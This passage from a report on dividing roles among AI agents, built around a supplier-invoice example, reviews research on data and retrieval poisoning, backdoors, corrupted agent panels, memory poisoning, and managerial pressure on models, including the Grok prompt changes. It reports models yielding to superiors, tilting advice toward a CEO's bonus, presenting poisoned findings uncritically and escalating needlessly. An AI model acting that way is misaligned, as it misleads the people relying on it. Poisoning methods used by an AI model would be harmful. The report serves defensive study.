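Dividing roles protects against poisoning only when the roles rely on different evidence. If a proposer and an approver read the same false record, they will agree on the wrong payment even though both are working as intended. This makes poisoning the hardest of the three threats for a divided system to defend against.

### One false record and four honest roles

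Suppose a fraudster replaces Norwood's account number in the supplier file, and Norwood then sends a genuine invoice. The draft matches the file, so all four roles do their jobs honestly and the money goes to the fraudster. The payment needed three principals by the measure in *AuthorityLens*, but anyone who could edit one line of the supplier file could redirect it.

More approvers don't help, because their errors on this payment have a correlation of 1. What matters is where the approver gets the number it compares with the draft:

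| Source the approver uses | What it finds |
|---|---|
| The supplier file | A match, so it approves |
| A nightly copy of the supplier file | A match, so it approves |
| The invoice | A mismatch, unless the fraudster also sent the invoice |
| The bank's record of the last payment to Norwood | A mismatch |
| The signed contract | A mismatch |

The last two sources work because the fraudster would have to corrupt them separately. A copy looks like a second source but takes its contents from the first. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to training data and to the documents an AI system retrieves, developing methods with measurable results and, in some cases, proofs.

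### Splitting the training data

A company might train a small model on past invoices to flag suspicious ones. An attacker who slips false examples into that collection can teach the model to pass his invoices. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of *k* partitions, using only the content of that example.
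2. The company trains one model on each partition.
3. Every model votes on a new invoice, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing an example changes only one partition, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes, the runner-up has *n*₂, and ties favour the winner, the answer stays the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

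(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2, rounded down.

Suppose 32 of 50 models vote "fraudulent", 12 vote "genuine" and six vote "unclear". At worst, a poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Ten could tie the vote at 22 each, but the tie would still go to "fraudulent". An eleventh could change the answer. If ties went to the runner-up, the vote could withstand only nine.

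Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one partition and may add the altered version to another. The guarantee therefore covers ten added examples but only five altered ones, whatever the poisoned examples contain.

The protection varies greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training examples on handwritten digits, but only 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting these parts overlap in a controlled way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning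 Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also covers backdoors, in which a hidden trigger in the input causes a wrong answer, provided the attacker has to poison training data to plant them.

Voting works here because thousands of past invoices contain roughly the same patterns. A majority vote requires several independent records of the same fact, so it can't protect Norwood's account number, which the company may have written down in only one place.

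### Splitting the retrieved documents

Many AI systems look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They normally put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can steer the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer the question several times, each time from a different small group of passages. In one version, ordinary software then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword. The model writes its final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

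RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in the passages he controlled. In most of their tests, he controlled one passage in ten. They note that useful clean passages must outnumber the malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone.

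Reducing answers to keywords also loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. It gets one answer from each document, uses a separate model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other, and selects the largest set of documents with no contradictions. If two sets are equally large, it selects the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. On a biography-writing task with GPT-4o mini, it scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and at least 78 when one document in ten contained a prompt injection. RobustRAG scored about 61 in each case.

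In another test, with 50 documents, ReliabilityRAG still performed decently after the attacker corrupted 40% of them, while RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster. But the attacker corrupted the lowest-ranked documents, which ReliabilityRAG relies on least. In a company's own files, a false record might well come first in the search results.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents each combination of documents as a point, with similar meanings close together, and picks the one at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. With a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy was 71% on one set of questions. The method needs most combinations to be clean, which is stricter than needing most documents to be clean. For example, ten documents make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two documents are poisoned,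 but only 21, less than half, if three are.

All three methods have trouble when the attacker fills the search results. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting up to five false documents per question in systems that retrieve five at a time. Their own system, ShieldRAG, gets a candidate answer from each document, runs a new search for each candidate, and excludes the documents that produced the candidates. It then answers from the new documents and what the model already knows. The table gives the attack success rate on general-knowledge questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

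| False documents per question | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 5% |

With three or more false documents, RobustRAG performs little better than ordinary RAG. ShieldRAG's advantage comes largely from checking each answer against fresh evidence. When Wei and colleagues had it reuse the original documents instead, the attack success rate with five false documents rose from 5% to 19%.

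The 5% result is less encouraging for an invoice system. Llama answered 81% of these questions correctly with no documents, so it could often recognise a false answer. It couldn't recognise a false account number for Norwood in the same way, because the real one wouldn't be in its training data. An attacker can also adapt to ShieldRAG's filter. On a harder set of questions, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 27% when the attacker knew the filter and could rewrite his documents up to ten times to get past it. He could probably do better by planting enough documents to fill the second search as well.

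### Panels with corrupted members

When evidence is split across agents, their answers still have to be combined, and many systems give that job to another agent. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when some of the agents giving answers are corrupt. Five peer agents each gave an answer and a reason, and a representative agent read them all and made the final choice. The corrupt peers argued for the same wrong answer.

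Most of the models tolerated one or two corrupt peers, but accuracy collapsed with three. With all five corrupt, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Using a reasoning model, o4-mini, as the representative did not prevent the collapse.

A majority vote would also fail with three corrupt members out of five. But a vote gives each member equal weight, whereas the way a peer argued could sway the representative. When a single corrupt peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of one representative, Qwen2.5 14B, fell by about ten percentage points on questions where the text clearly gave the answer. In one case, a smaller Qwen model received the right answer from four peers but chose the answer of the fifth, which ran on a larger Qwen model. Corrupt peers from the representative's own model family were sometimes more persuasive than a stronger model from another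 family.

The danger may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because Ko and colleagues told the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", which encourages it to follow the majority, and they used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is still sound to have ordinary software count the votes, because a corrupt member then gains nothing by arguing well. Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its reviewer for a similar reason.

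*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, suggests that systems of several agents may resist data poisoning better than a single model, but it gives no evidence. A panel of agents can outvote a poisoned member only if most of the others did not read the same poisoned data. If all five agents on a panel consult the false supplier file, all five are compromised.

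### Poisoned datasets in AI research

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested poisoning on agents that find their own data. For each of five research topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they falsified a copy of a genuine dataset and added a misleading description. They put each copy in a private folder on a data-sharing site, where only their test agents could see it. Then they asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research each topic, without mentioning any dataset.

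The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of 450 runs. They presented its false findings without any caveat in 50% of runs and flagged a problem with the data in only 6%, usually attributing it to an honest error. The attack worked about equally well whether the false data contradicted the genuine finding or exaggerated it.

A prompt that asked for critical analysis seemed to make the agents more resistant. The share of runs with a poisoned conclusion fell from 61% with the shortest prompt to 27% with the critical one. But the agents rarely recognised the false data with either prompt, flagging it in 3% of runs with the shortest and 6% with the critical one. Part of the drop came from agents that never retrieved the dataset because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. The download rate fell from 91% to 77%. Other agents downloaded the data but left it out for reasons unrelated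 to its accuracy, such as a poor fit with the statistical method the prompt called for. An attacker could undo much of this accidental protection by making the dataset easier to find and better suited to the analysis.

Retrieving the genuine dataset as well did not reliably help. The false description sometimes included a claim that the original had methodological flaws, and some agents accepted this and treated the genuine data as suspect. The approver in an invoice system could make the same mistake if the supplier file contained a poisoned note that the contract was out of date. The approver should therefore have a fixed rule, set before it reads either source, for which one takes precedence.

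Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences. In the first, they told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. In the second, they added a provenance audit, in which the agent looked for papers that cite the dataset, signs of popularity, statistical anomalies, conflicts with related datasets and signs of deliberate manipulation. In the last column of the table, a dataset counts as flagged if at least one of the three agents flagged it.

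| Defence | False data affected the results | One agent flagged it | At least one of three flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 8% | 20% |
| Scientist persona | 55% | 31% | 72% |
| Persona and provenance audit | 9% | 77% | 96% |

With the audit, any run that presented the false findings included a caveat. Conflict with other datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. This supports splitting the evidence, since the most useful check compared the suspect data with data from elsewhere. However, the attacker had not adapted to the audit, and a more careful one could at least avoid the anomalies.

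The gain from pooling three agents is surprisingly large, given how often different models make the same mistakes. If each agent had detected the false data independently at the average rate, at least one would have flagged it about 22%, 67% and 99% of the time, close to the actual figures. Shared errors may therefore matter less when agents investigate in their own ways than when they all judge the same text. Acting on a flag from any one agent also adds false alarms, but the audit wrongly rejected genuine data in only three runs.

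### Models and memory that several roles share

None of these defences helps if the attacker has corrupted the model that reads the data. RobustRAG separates the passages into groups, but the same model reads every group, so a backdoor in that model could affect all the answers at once. A proposer and an approver that run on one model have the same problem.

Planting a backdoor may take less effort than people once assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and training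 a model to approve fraudulent payments could well be harder.

If corrupting each model takes about 250 poisoned documents, partition-and-vote would force an attacker to plant many more. In the earlier vote of 32 to 12, he would have to corrupt 11 of the 50 models, which would take about 2,750 documents aimed at the right partitions. But training 50 large language models, each on a fiftieth of the data, would be expensive and make each one worse. A company can more easily buy its proposer and approver from different developers. This protects well against someone who tampers with one developer's model, but less well against poisoned web pages, because both developers may have collected them.

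The company can also keep a trigger phrase from reaching the approver by showing the approver only the account number and amount, or by having ordinary software do the comparison.

Shared memory is easier to poison than a model, because agents write to it as they work. The attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory needed only one malicious document or website. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, describes how false information could spread among agents that share a knowledge base. One agent reads a false entry, bases its work on it, and writes the result back. After a few rounds, several entries support the original false one, and an approver looking for a second source will find one of these.

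Ge tested whether a separate model can catch actions triggered by poisoned documents. The model received the task and the proposed action and judged whether they were consistent. Five language models blocked between 92% and 98.5% of the triggered actions, but they also refused between 3% and 38% of legitimate ones. This is encouraging for blatant attacks, such as Ge's example of an agent that should summarise meeting notes but instead tries to download and run a program. A payment to Norwood with a false account number is different, because it looks exactly like the task the clerk assigned.

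A company also needs to know which agent wrote each memory entry, so it can remove everything that came from a poisoned source. Ge examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found that it stores its memory in text files that an administrator can read. But a compromised agent could change or delete the activity log, which holds the evidence of where an entry came from.

### Requiring two approvals to change the data

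The supplier file needs its own separation of duties, because whoever can change it alone can redirect every later payment to that supplier. For a new account number, dual approval could work like this:

1. The agent that reads Norwood's email drafts the change, with the old number, the new number and the email that prompted it. It has no permission to edit the file.
2. A clerk calls Norwood on the number in the signed contract and asks whether the change is genuine.
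3. Software checks that the drafter and the clerk are different parties, enters exactly the number that the clerk approved, and keeps the old one.
4. The first payment to the new account waits a few days, during which Norwood's usual contact gets a notice of the change.

The phone call matters more than the second signature. If the clerk only checks that the email looks genuine, both approvals rely on what the fraudster wrote. The phone number must also come from somewhere other than the email or the supplier file, since the fraudster may have changed it there.

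Alhindi's accounts-payable team had no such rule, so its coordinator could redirect a supplier's payments on its own. *ContextNest* applies part of the rule to documents by preventing reviewers from approving their own versions.

The main poisoning experiments provide no direct evidence for dual approval of data changes, because none measured how many false entries a second approver would stop. Wei and colleagues, Ge, and Gyevnár and colleagues started with the false material already in place, and Alhindi fixed the payee problem by replacing the agent that read the emails, not by requiring a second approval. The nearest evidence is ShieldRAG's improvement when it checks answers against documents it has not yet used, but that check happens when the system reads the data, not when someone changes it.

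The case for trying it on supplier records is still strong. A supplier rarely changes banks, so a company with 500 suppliers might need only one or two of these calls a week, few enough for a person to take each one seriously. One careful check when the number changes also protects every later payment. The check won't catch false numbers already in the file, which the company would have to find by comparing the file with its contracts and past payments.

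Dual approval works much less well for an agent's working memory. An agent may save dozens of notes a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Limiting what the notes can affect is more practical. For example, the agent could remember that Norwood sends invoices late in the month, while the gate accepts account numbers only from the supplier file.

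## Does dividing roles protect against pressure from the institution in charge?

Dividing roles protects against institutional pressure only if the person applying the pressure cannot instruct, reconfigure or replace the holders of every role. Adding agents does little to stop a boss who controls all of them, though dividing roles still hinders an employee acting alone.

A finance director who wants the consultant's invoice paid without a contract could argue with the agent, change its instructions, or choose a more compliant checker. Protecting against each of these moves requires a different second party.

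| What the director does | Division that could help | Who has to hold the second role |
|---|---|---|
| Argues with the agent or pulls rank | An approver that checks the evidence and never reads the director's messages | A person or agent the director cannot give orders to |
| Changes the agent's instructions or the approval rule | A second signature, without which the software refuses the change | Someone the director cannot dismiss, such as an officer who answers to the board |
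| Chooses or pays the checker | Someone else assigns, pays and tests the checker | A party outside the company, such as a regulator, an insurer or the bank |

### Arguing with the model

Recent commercial models resist pressure fairly well when a superior or a client merely disagrees with them. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had nine models assist a senior associate at an audit firm. Each model read a fictional client's accounts and estimated how large a reserve the client should have recorded, for example for unsold stock. It then learned that the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) considered the estimate too high or too low, but not why. Under auditing standards, an estimate should change only in response to evidence, so a model that followed them would have kept its estimate.

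A client trying to make its profits look higher would want a lower estimate, but the three GPT-6 and three Claude models seldom lowered one, whoever asked. They raised estimates more often, in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure and 19% when the fellow associate did, compared with 4% after a neutral message. Two of the three open models followed the partner. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48, and both raised it about as readily.

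In a further test, the partner or the CFO added a hint about the human associate's career, for example by mentioning that a promotion round was coming or that the client might offer a job. The models gave in less often after these hints, on 52 of 1,484 trials, compared with 194 of 1,484 when the partner or CFO added an irrelevant remark instead. Many of the models escalated the matter to someone more senior in the firm.

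| Model | Gave in to the partner (irrelevant remark) | Escalated after the partner's hint | Escalated after the client's hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 11% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% | 3% | 100% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 3% | 9% | 3% |
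| Qwen3.8 27B | 42% | 45% | 98% |

These shares are averages across requests for higher and lower estimates. Qwen's 42% is well below its earlier rate because even an irrelevant remark made some models less compliant.

The partner's column is more relevant than the client's to pressure from the institution in charge, and the models' results differ in that column. Claude Opus 5.5 escalated every time the client hinted at a job and never when the partner mentioned a promotion. That may be reasonable, since the professional codes Wang cites let the accountant decide whether to report a mere hint. But a company can't assume that a model that resists outsiders will also report the company's own management.

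The pressure was also mild, because each challenge was a single message without an argument. A real director would follow up with reasons and then orders. Wang did not test whether a user instruction such as "accept the partner's figure" would override the models' resistance, but warned that the resistance is worth little if a simple prompt can remove it.

### Three specialists and one decision

Wang tested one agent at a time, so the experiment can't show whether a second role would have helped. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) did test separate roles, using 600 scenarios they built from public sources such as accident investigations and emergency records. In one, a chief pilot assigns a pilot to a night passenger flight, although the pilot has not done the night take-offs and landings the company requires on that aircraft. The model plays the pilot and must cooperate,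 refuse or escalate. It should refuse, because the pilot knows the requirement hasn't been met and has the standing to say no.

Every request came in four wordings that kept the facts, and therefore the right answer, the same. One was neutral, one stressed urgency, one invoked the requester's authority ("As chief pilot, I'm assigning you"), and one appealed to conformity by asking the pilot to help the team.

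Eight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled the cases in three setups. In the first, a single agent decided. In the second, a specialist assessed whether the request broke policy, hid some harm or needed oversight, and then a responder decided. In the third, three specialists each assessed one of these questions and discussed the case if they disagreed, and then a responder decided. The table gives averages over the eight models.

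| | One agent | One specialist and a responder | Three specialists and a responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.1% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Needless escalation | 3.8% | 15.8% | 28.3% |
| Correct when it chose to cooperate | 64% | 79% | 84% |
| Same answer to all four wordings | 83.9% | 82.0% | 72.6% |

Dividing the judgement made the system less accurate overall and less consistent under pressure. Sheshanarayana and Magar trace much of the needless escalation to the responder, which often gave too much weight to one cautious specialist. Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. For most models, a simple majority vote among the specialists escalated less than the responder did.

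A company worried about being pushed into bad payments would care most about the third row. When the three-specialist system agreed to a request, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for a single agent. Most of that gain came from the weaker models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro only improved from 90% to 91%.

The drop in consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks. With three specialists, some answers changed between the neutral and authority wordings, but accuracy was about 56% for both. Each system answered each case only once per wording. Systems with more steps have more opportunities for random variation, so without repeated runs of the same wording, nobody can tell how much of the inconsistency came from pressure.

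All the specialists were exposed to the pressure. They ran on the same model and read the same request in the same wording, with an instruction not to let urgency or authority sway them. A better test would give one role the facts of the case but not the chief pilot's message. The payment approver could work this way. The approver would read the contract if the director found it and it went into the file, but would not be told if the director merely insisted.

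When the pressure comes from above, escalation may send the case straight back to the person applying it. If the finance director is that person, an agent that refers the missing contract to the director has followed the procedure but protected nobody. Wang suggests giving agents a direct channel to a designated recipient, which could be a person or another model. To protect against institutional pressure, that recipient must be someone the director doesn't supervise.

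### Does it matter whom the model reports to?

A model's advice can shift towards its supervisor's interests even when the supervisor asks for nothing. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fictional CEO would get a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. Eight models had to recommend how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. Cutting either would raise this year's income and might cost the company more later. The company was $30,000 short of the target in half of the trials and already above it in the other half. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the CEO, the board or an outside audit firm.

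When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the CEO recommended cuts that were larger by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for models reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. The 3.8-point gap between the CEO and auditor groups is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), but two other checks support it. The bonus had no detectable effect on an equipment decision that didn't affect operating income. In a follow-up where every model reported to the CEO, the bonus shifted recommendations by 12.2 points if it went to the CEO and 4.2 if it went to another executive.

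Five of the eight models responded clearly to the CEO's bonus, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All eight are older than the models in Wang's audit experiment, so current models may do better.

Reporting to an outsider reduced the bias by about half. Telling the model in one sentence that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence its advice worked better, cutting the shift from 9.7 points to 1.9 in a smaller panel of four models. Asking the model to consider all stakeholders barely helped. But the operator writes these instructions and can delete them. The "auditor" in this experiment was only a name in a prompt and could not read the advice or object to it.

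### Changing the instructions: the Grok cases

A director who can edit an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, doesn't need to persuade it. The director could add a rule that an email from the director counts as a contract. In 2025, the AI company xAI said twice within three months that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation.

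In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reported that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said a single employee had made the change. Windows Central quotes him saying that the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change. If Babuschkin's account is right, one person could rewrite Grok's instructions without anyone else's approval.

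On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on the social network X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal policies. According to IT-Online, xAI also admitted that the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts. So although xAI had a review process by May, the smallest coalition that could change the live prompt, in the terms of *AuthorityLens*, still had one member.

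The company announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- Additional checks would stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- A team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained such access or why nobody noticed at first. Without that explanation, outsiders can't judge whether the new checks fix the problem.

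Outsiders can easily track only one of the three promises, publication, and xAI's record on it is mixed. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text appeared nowhere in the history of published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested publishing every new prompt automatically. By November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems.

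The releases then seem to have stopped. The GitHub page of xAI, now renamed SpaceXAI, lists updates to other projects in September 2026, but the last update to the Grok prompts was on November 18, 2025. The prompts may not have changed in those ten months, but more likely the company stopped publishing them. Similarly, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that the company appeared not to have updated any articles in Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia, since April 24, 2026, and that it had not told anyone.

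An enforced second signature would probably have stopped the changes in February and May, if xAI's account of them is accurate. It would have done much less to prevent another change in July. Fortune (2025) reported that users saw Grok's answers move to the right after xAI itself altered the prompt. Musk had earlier complained that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media". A colleague asked to countersign a change that the company's leadership wants has little reason to refuse and may have a lot to lose by refusing.

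Outsiders also have only xAI's word that the earlier changes were unauthorised. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people began asking soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were influencing its answers for political reasons. A change log that the company could not edit would help settle such questions by recording who approved each version.

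For the invoice system, requiring two signatures on rule changes would stop the finance director from altering the approval rule alone, as long as the second signer doesn't work for the director. Swapping the model, retraining it or giving it new tools must also require two signatures, because someone could use any of these changes to get the same result without editing the prompt.

### Choosing and paying the checker: the Gujarat trial

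An outside firm acting as a checker can still give the answer its client wants. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

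The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

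The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would achieve separately. It does show that formal independence is not enough, since the auditors in both groups worked for separate companies and had the same formal duty to tell the truth.

Some of this applies to AI reviewers, because the company that sells the reviewer depends on its customers, even though the model itself has no fee to lose. An operator who finds a reviewer too strict can loosen its instructions or buy another, which gives vendors a reason to sell reviewers that rarely refuse. If an insurer or a bank chose and paid for the reviewer, the vendor would have to satisfy someone who loses money when a bad payment goes through.

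Random assignment would also make it harder for the director to keep resubmitting an invoice to the same reviewer until it passes. It would help less if the available models make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges often did. Better incentives can correct dishonesty, which was most of the auditors' problem in Gujarat, but they do not correct mistakes that every reviewer makes.

Repeat checks cost less for AI than for chimneys. An outside tester can store a case and run the reviewer on it again, or plant a thousand false invoices for little money. But the operator could show the tester a strict reviewer and use a lax one for real payments, so the tester has to sample live decisions. The tester also needs a right answer to compare with. Someone can look up whether a contract exists, but choosing between $2.2 million and $2.4 million as a reserve for unsold stock is partly a judgement,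 and a biased reviewer could defend either figure.

The regulator is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's pollution board could require plants to accept the auditor it assigned and could punish plants that broke pollution limits, which is probably why honest reports led to cleaner air. Most companies that run AI agents face no such authority. In the invoice system, the bank comes closest because it can refuse to move the money.

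### Is one operator one party?

The argument against internal division is that a company's agents are all one party. If one operator writes the instructions for the proposer, the approver and the payer, and can replace any of them, all three will eventually do what the operator wants. On this view, adding a fourth agent changes nothing, because the operator configures that one too.

*AuthorityLens* doesn't detect the problem because it holds the configuration constant while it counts principals. Suppose the audit also counted editing the configuration as a way to make a payment, and the finance director could edit it alone. The director could then bring about all three reachable outcomes in the earlier invoice example without help, and Authority Separation would fall from 2.00 to 1.00, the same as for a single agent with every duty.

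Dividing roles does not protect against pressure from the top of an organisation, but it can protect against pressure from people with less authority, because "the operator" is usually many people with different powers. A finance director, for example, may have authority over the accounts department but none over the software team. The director then cannot change the approval rule privately and has to ask an administrator, who can refuse, tell the board or keep the email as evidence.

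Dividing roles also protects against insiders acting alone. They committed about half of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and xAI blamed its February case on a single employee. Requiring a second signature from a colleague helps most in these cases, because the colleague has no reason to go along with the change.

Internal division also leaves a record. If the approver refuses the consultant's invoice on Monday and the approval rule changes on Tuesday, an auditor can compare the two entries. This may deter a director who expects somebody to check. But the record has to be complete and outside the operator's control, and Grok's published prompts met neither condition. The company entered them by hand, left out an important version, and could stop publishing them at any time.

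AI agents can report pressure that a frightened employee might not. In Wang's experiment, agents across the nine models escalated the matter in 611 of the 742 trials in which the client hinted at a job. If such reports went automatically to the board's audit committee, a manager would have trouble hiding the pressure. The manager could still switch the reports off, so the committee would also need to control that setting.

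No experiment seems to have tested the argument directly. Wang and Sheshanarayana and Magar applied pressure through words, and in POLIS the prohibited route had a larger payoff for the planner, but in each case one research team configured every agent. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical approvers, one that the manager applying the pressure can reconfigure and one that only an outside party can reconfigure.

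Until someone runs that test, a company can at least check whether one person controls every role. For each role, it can list who can edit the instructions, replace the model, overrule a verdict and delete the log. If the same person appears under every role, the division will not protect against that person. Often the easiest fix is to move one role out of that person's control. For example, a company could have its bank require a second approval from someone outside the finance department, and let only a board vote change that requirement. The finance director could then rewrite every prompt and still be unable to send the money alone.

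Moving a role outside the company helps only if the operator cannot easily take it back. An outside reviewer whose contract the finance director can cancel is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

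## Do designs modelled on branches of government work better than simpler ones?

There is no good evidence that designs modelled on branches of government resist attacks better than a gate and a reviewer do. Neither of the two most detailed proposals has been fully tested. In the one experiment that compared several forms of government, a simple chain of agents scored highest on average and an imitation of the US federal government scored lowest.

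Dividing work among a proposer, an approver and a payer doesn't determine who writes the approval rules or who settles disputes about them. Government-like designs assign rule-making, execution and judging to different parties. Chen and colleagues trace the concern behind these designs to James Madison, who in 1788 warned against the "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department". Madison's remedy relied on officials having personal motives to resist each other, but AI agents don't have such motives unless someone supplies them.

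Chang (2025) proposed an early design modelled on branches of government in *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework*. A language model acts as the executive, a component called DIKE sets ethical limits like a legislature, and another called ERIS interprets them in context like a court. Unlike the later designs, which govern agents' actions, this framework governs what a model writes.

### AgentCity

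*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, March 2026) argues that current software lets the same agent plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and proposes three branches instead. One sets the rules for a job, one does the job inside secure hardware, and one checks the result before anything irreversible happens. The paper names more than sixty institutions to support this design, but its only case study, a cross-border financial settlement, is hypothetical. It cites a benchmark in which 84.3% of attacks on agents succeeded, which is evidence that agents are vulnerable but not that the three branches would protect them. Ruan works for the foundation behind NetX, the blockchain on which the system would run.

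A month later, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, turned the idea into a more specific design for agents that belong to different owners. Suppose Norwood, its customers and their shippers each bring agents to a shared marketplace. A job would go through these steps:

1. An agent proposes how to divide the job, with a budget and deadlines. At least five agents have to sponsor the proposal.
2. The agents debate for up to three rounds and then rank the options. The vote counts only if 60% of them take part.
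3. Software checks the winning proposal against limits that only humans can change. It then becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that enforces the agreed terms.
4. Agents bid for the tasks. Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent that did it has to submit a fingerprint of its activity log, so it cannot rewrite the log later. Software freezes the task if the agent's behaviour looks unusual.
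5. A panel of humans settles disputes. It can freeze an agent or take money from the deposit that the agent's owner put up.

Ruan and Zhang summarise this as agents legislating, software executing and humans adjudicating. Saying that software executes is a little misleading, since agents still do the tasks and the contract only controls which recorded actions they can take.

Each branch sees different information. The legislating agents see performance data but not what happens inside a task. The executors see the contract but not the debate behind it. The human panel sees the activity logs and the votes but cannot give orders to either branch. Hiding the debate keeps persuasive arguments away from the executors, much as Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from its reviewer, but it would not protect them from a false account number added to the contract during the debate.

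The deposits are meant to supply the motive that Madison relied on, because an owner loses money if its agent misbehaves. The human judges put up deposits too. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of a job's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. Their conclusion holds only if the briber can steal less than that share. With seven judges and a job worth $48,000, bribing the necessary five would cost about $34,300, so someone who could take the whole sum would still profit.

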